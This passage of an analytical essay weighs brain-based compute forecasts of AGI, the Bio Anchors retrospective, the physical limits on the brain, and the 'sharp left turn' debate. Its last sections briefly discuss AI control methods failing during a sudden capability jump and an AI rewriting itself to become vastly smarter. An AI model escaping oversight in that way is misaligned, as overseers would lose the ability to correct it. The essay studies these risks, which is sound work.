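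In his main argument, which doesn't depend on Moravec's record, Yudkowsky compares computation to energy. A brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky thinks brains and AGI will use computation just as differently, and that comparing the amounts seems reasonable only because we don't know the details of how either would use it.

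The choice of resource matters. Over a billion seconds, a brain uses $2\times10^{10}$ joules, or about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so performing Grok 4's $5\times10^{26}$ operations on H100s would take $3.5\times10^{14}$ joules, even at full speed. Grok 4 would have used 500 lifetimes of computation but over 17,000 lifetimes of energy.

But the comparison of computation is less flawed than the comparison of power. Carlsmith estimates how many operations would be enough to reproduce what the brain does, and no similar argument shows that 20 watts would be enough for a chip. So if Carlsmith is right, some program can reach human ability with that many operations. Yudkowsky could accept this, since he is confident that a good enough designer would need even fewer. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel.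 A chip can perform a billion steps a second one after another, and some tasks take much less computation that way.

He concludes that brain-based figures are likely to be too high once researchers know enough, but are useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. A graph of computing power shows only how much hardware is available, while the date also depends on what researchers know and how much hardware they need given that knowledge.

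Cotra did account for better algorithms, by assuming that the computation needed for a given task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that by this rule, someone in 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a world champion in 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. The methods of 2006 couldn't have done that. In the discussion below the essay, Mark Xu suggested that this is because each algorithm gains little from more computation past some point, and that point comes later for newer algorithms. If so, old and new algorithms perform about equally well on small computers but very differently on large ones, and no single halving time can describe progress.

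### The precedent of flight

Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, published eleven months before Yudkowsky's essay, defended the lifetime comparison with an example from aviation. Aeroplanes flew without needing many abilities that birds had and late 19th-century machines lacked. A sceptic at the time could have pointed out that birds flapped their wings, responded to tiny eddies in the air and soared for hours without anyone understanding how.

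Kokotajlo guessed that engineers had needed an engine with enough power for its weight, and that powered flight arrived soon after engines matched bird muscle on that measure. An assistant then collected data on historical engines, which fitted the guess. Extra power also makes aircraft easier to design. Even a crude design could fly with an engine 100 times as powerful for its weight, and Kokotajlo thinks larger networks and longer training similarly reduce how clever AI researchers need to be.

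The same essay explains why the brain would look intricate even if a simple but larger network could do the same job. A brain ten times the size would need ten times the energy and wouldn't fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times as long would give predators far more opportunities to attack. And a brain with no instincts might be very capable but have no interest in reproducing. So a feature that brains have and machines lack is evidence that AGI is far away only if AGI needs that feature and engineers won't soon find a way to provide it.

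This is a strong reply to people who think AGI must be distant because the brain is complicated or mysterious, but it gives less support to the figure of $10^{24}$. Kokotajlo calls the precedent weak evidence and wants someone to study other inventions that have a biological counterpart. Physics also made bird muscle a useful benchmark, since birds and aeroplanes both have to lift their own weight through the same air. We have no comparable theory for calculating how many operations intelligence takes regardless of the algorithm, and Yudkowsky denies that there is such a number.

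### How Cotra's forecast has aged

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's assumptions with what has happened since. It draws on a 2025 report by John Crox, who used Epoch's data to check Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra and Davidson were close on how fast spending would grow and chip prices would fall. But they expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they actually became about 3 times as efficient. Effective computation, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, has therefore grown by a factor of 10.7 a year rather than the 3.6 they expected.

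Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built, and warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

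We can see how much the error matters with a simplified calculation. Suppose that in 2020 AI needed $10^{12}$ times more effective computation to become transformative. At a growth rate of 3.6 a year, this takes

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10}3.6}\approx 21.6\text{ years}$$

and at 10.7 a year it takes 11.7 years. The date moves from about 2042 to about 2032. (Davidson's model, which also lets AI speed up AI research, gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers.) By contrast, if Carlsmith's estimate for the brain were ten times too low, the date would move by only about a year at the faster rate. What went wrong was a forecast about engineers, and the neuroscience hardly mattered.

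The retrospective also says that Cotra's anchors have held up well, but this is harder to establish because nobody has yet built the system whose requirements they estimate. The main evidence is that the corrected model gives dates similar to those many people now expect. Those people could be wrong, and some may have based their expectations on Cotra's model. The retrospective rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds using tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. But METR defines length as the time a task takes skilled people, while Cotra's horizon is how long a network has to wait for feedback during training. A network could learn to do day-long tasks from much shorter examples.

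Yudkowsky's record is mixed too. He expected AGI before 2050, because he thought either deep learning or its successor would get there by then. If it took until the 2040s, he expected researchers to build it with a method that nobody yet knew. No successor has appeared, and progress in deep learning has been fairly predictable. But he was right that Cotra's median was probably too late.

### Is the brain close to the limits of physics?

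Cannell thinks evolution has made the brain about as efficient as a physical learning machine of its kind can be. This is a stronger claim than that the brain shows how much computation is enough for AGI. Chipmakers are running out of ways to shrink their circuits, so he expects they will have to imitate the brain more closely to catch up with it. If he is right, an AGI would have to be brain-like and couldn't quickly become millions of times more efficient by redesigning itself.

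The relevant limit comes from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ releases at least

$$k_BT\ln2$$

of heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules, so 20 watts would be enough to erase nearly $7\times10^{21}$ bits a second. Yudkowsky says the brain is about half a million times less efficient than this limit, because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane after each signal. Cannell replies that the limit applies only to an extremely slow and unreliable device. A useful one has to erase bits quickly and with few errors, and has to send signals along wires, all of which costs more energy. Readers with some knowledge of physics have disputed these calculations, and the gap between the brain and the best practical device remains uncertain.

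Even if Cannell is right about the physics, a machine can make up for poor efficiency by being larger and using more power. An AGI that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would need 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than most companies pay an engineer. A one-gigawatt power station produces as much power as 50 million brains use. Aeroplanes use energy less efficiently than birds do, as Kokotajlo points out, but they can carry hundreds of people.

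Cannell accepts that AI can greatly surpass people. He disputes Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI slightly smarter than its designers rewrites itself on the same hardware and rapidly becomes vastly more intelligent. Physical limits are relevant to that scenario because an AI that needs more chips has to wait for someone to make them. But those limits restrict gains from better hardware more than gains from better software. The threefold yearly improvement in algorithms has required no new physics, and nobody knows how much further algorithms can improve.

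It also doesn't follow that AGI must resemble the brain. If engineers had to match the brain's efficiency with similar materials, physics might force them towards a similar design. But their systems can be much less efficient, so they have more designs to choose from.

### Which human limits would a machine share?

A machine that isn't limited by the size of a skull or the length of a human life may also think differently from people. In 2020 the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths argued that three limits explain much of what is distinctive about human intelligence: people live for a limited time, have limited computation, and communicate slowly. To judge whether a human trait will appear in an AGI, we can therefore ask which limit produced it.

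| Human trait | Limit behind it | How a machine's situation differs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong expectations that allow learning from few examples | Short life | It can learn from more experience than any person could have, though some data remain scarce |
| Rules of thumb, selective attention, splitting problems into parts | Fixed amount of computation | Its owners can add chips, at a cost |
| Language, teaching, institutions | Slow communication | Copies can exchange files or learned parameters |

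Brains and computers differ most in communication. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and others compared 17 languages and found that people convey about 39 bits a second when they speak. If a brain stored one bit in each of $10^{14}$ synapses, reading all those bits aloud would take about 81,000 years. A 100-gigabit-per-second data link could copy them in 17 minutes. People can't copy an experienced doctor, so they spend years teaching each new one, whereas a company that has trained one AI doctor can run thousands of copies the same day.

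Machines also have limited computation, though their limit is looser than ours. Any physical mind needs shortcuts, but an AGI's may differ from ours. We should expect to learn from people that an AGI will need shortcuts, but not much about which ones it will use.

Engineers may also choose to keep some of these limits. AI systems that work together often send each other messages in ordinary language, which is slower than exchanging internal activity but lets people read the messages. An AI without a particular human limit may also still have the trait that the limit produced in people. For example, a language model can have habits of thought that arose from humans' small working memory, because it learned from text that humans wrote.

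Griffiths's three limits don't explain everything distinctive about people. Fear of heights and love of one's children, for example, have more to do with what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce than with limited time or computation.

### Does human history foretell a sudden jump?

Our ancestors' brains grew over millions of years, during which they made little more than stone tools. Then, in perhaps 100,000 years, people spread across the world, invented farming and landed on the Moon, with only small changes to their brains. Some alignment researchers expect AI to make a similar jump. Evolution was a slow learning process that produced a much faster one, the human brain, and gradient descent might likewise produce a system that learns much faster than gradient descent does. In 2022 Soares called such a jump a "sharp left turn" and warned that methods for controlling AI might stop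 working when it happened.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Pope gives a different explanation for the human jump. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it disappears when they die. Only genes pass reliably to the next generation, and they change slowly. Once people could teach their children, some of each generation's learning survived. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step that evolution takes. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of this learning, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

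The calculation is rough because it treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of natural selection, and because much of what each child learns, every other child already knows. Even if the answer is 1,000 times too high, though, culture is still 100 times as fast as evolution. Pope's explanation also fits the timing, since the jump required a new way to keep knowledge rather than a new kind of brain.

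AI companies have no comparable store of wasted learning to release. They put most of their computation into training one large model, while evolution in effect trained billions of brains and threw each of them away. They do usually start each new model from scratch, but this wastes less than it seems to. If every model uses ten times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier models together used

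$$\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{1000}+\dots=\frac{1}{9}$$

as much as the newest. Reusing all of it perfectly would add only about 11%.

This argument may overlook that language models also learn during a conversation, and normally lose what they learned when it ends. If models could keep and share these lessons, the result might be something like the invention of culture. Pope has answered a similar objection by saying that learning from examples in a prompt isn't clearly faster than ordinary training, and works best in situations like those the model has already seen. That reply was reasonable in 2023, but it gets weaker as models learn more from long tasks they do by themselves.

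Pope accepts that AI could progress rapidly, either by speeding up AI research or by setting up its own experiments and training on the results. Pope expects these changes to be less abrupt than the jump in human capabilities, and thinks researchers can study them in existing systems, which an analogy with evolution alone wouldn't let them do.

Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model for AI training, but he still expects a sharp change. In a 2025 review of the dispute, he argued that the human ability that matters is autonomous learning, which means coming up with ideas, judging which ones make sense, and building on those without limit. Early humans had no older civilisation to learn from, so they had to create the culture they passed on. Language models have mostly learned from people who had already done this work. An AI that could do all of it alone could go far beyond what people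 know, and developers might have tested their safety methods only on systems without this ability.

Such an AI could also start from a better position than our ancestors did. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes describes early culture as a chicken-and-egg problem, because sharing ideas was useless until others listened, and listening was useless until others had ideas to share. AGI programmers can skip this stage by giving their system a library. The tens of thousands of years that people took to get from art to science are therefore a poor guide to how long an equally good learner would need.

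So far, AI's changes of pace have been small by comparison. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds only two clear ones. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and the length of task that AI systems can complete began to grow faster around 2024, when companies began to let models reason for longer before answering. In January 2026 METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019, and later estimates put the recent figure nearer four months. Progress therefore became about twice as fast, which is far less than 100,000 times. This supports Pope's account of current methods, but Byrnes expects the jump to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, and we can't infer from the record of language models how fast that one would improve.
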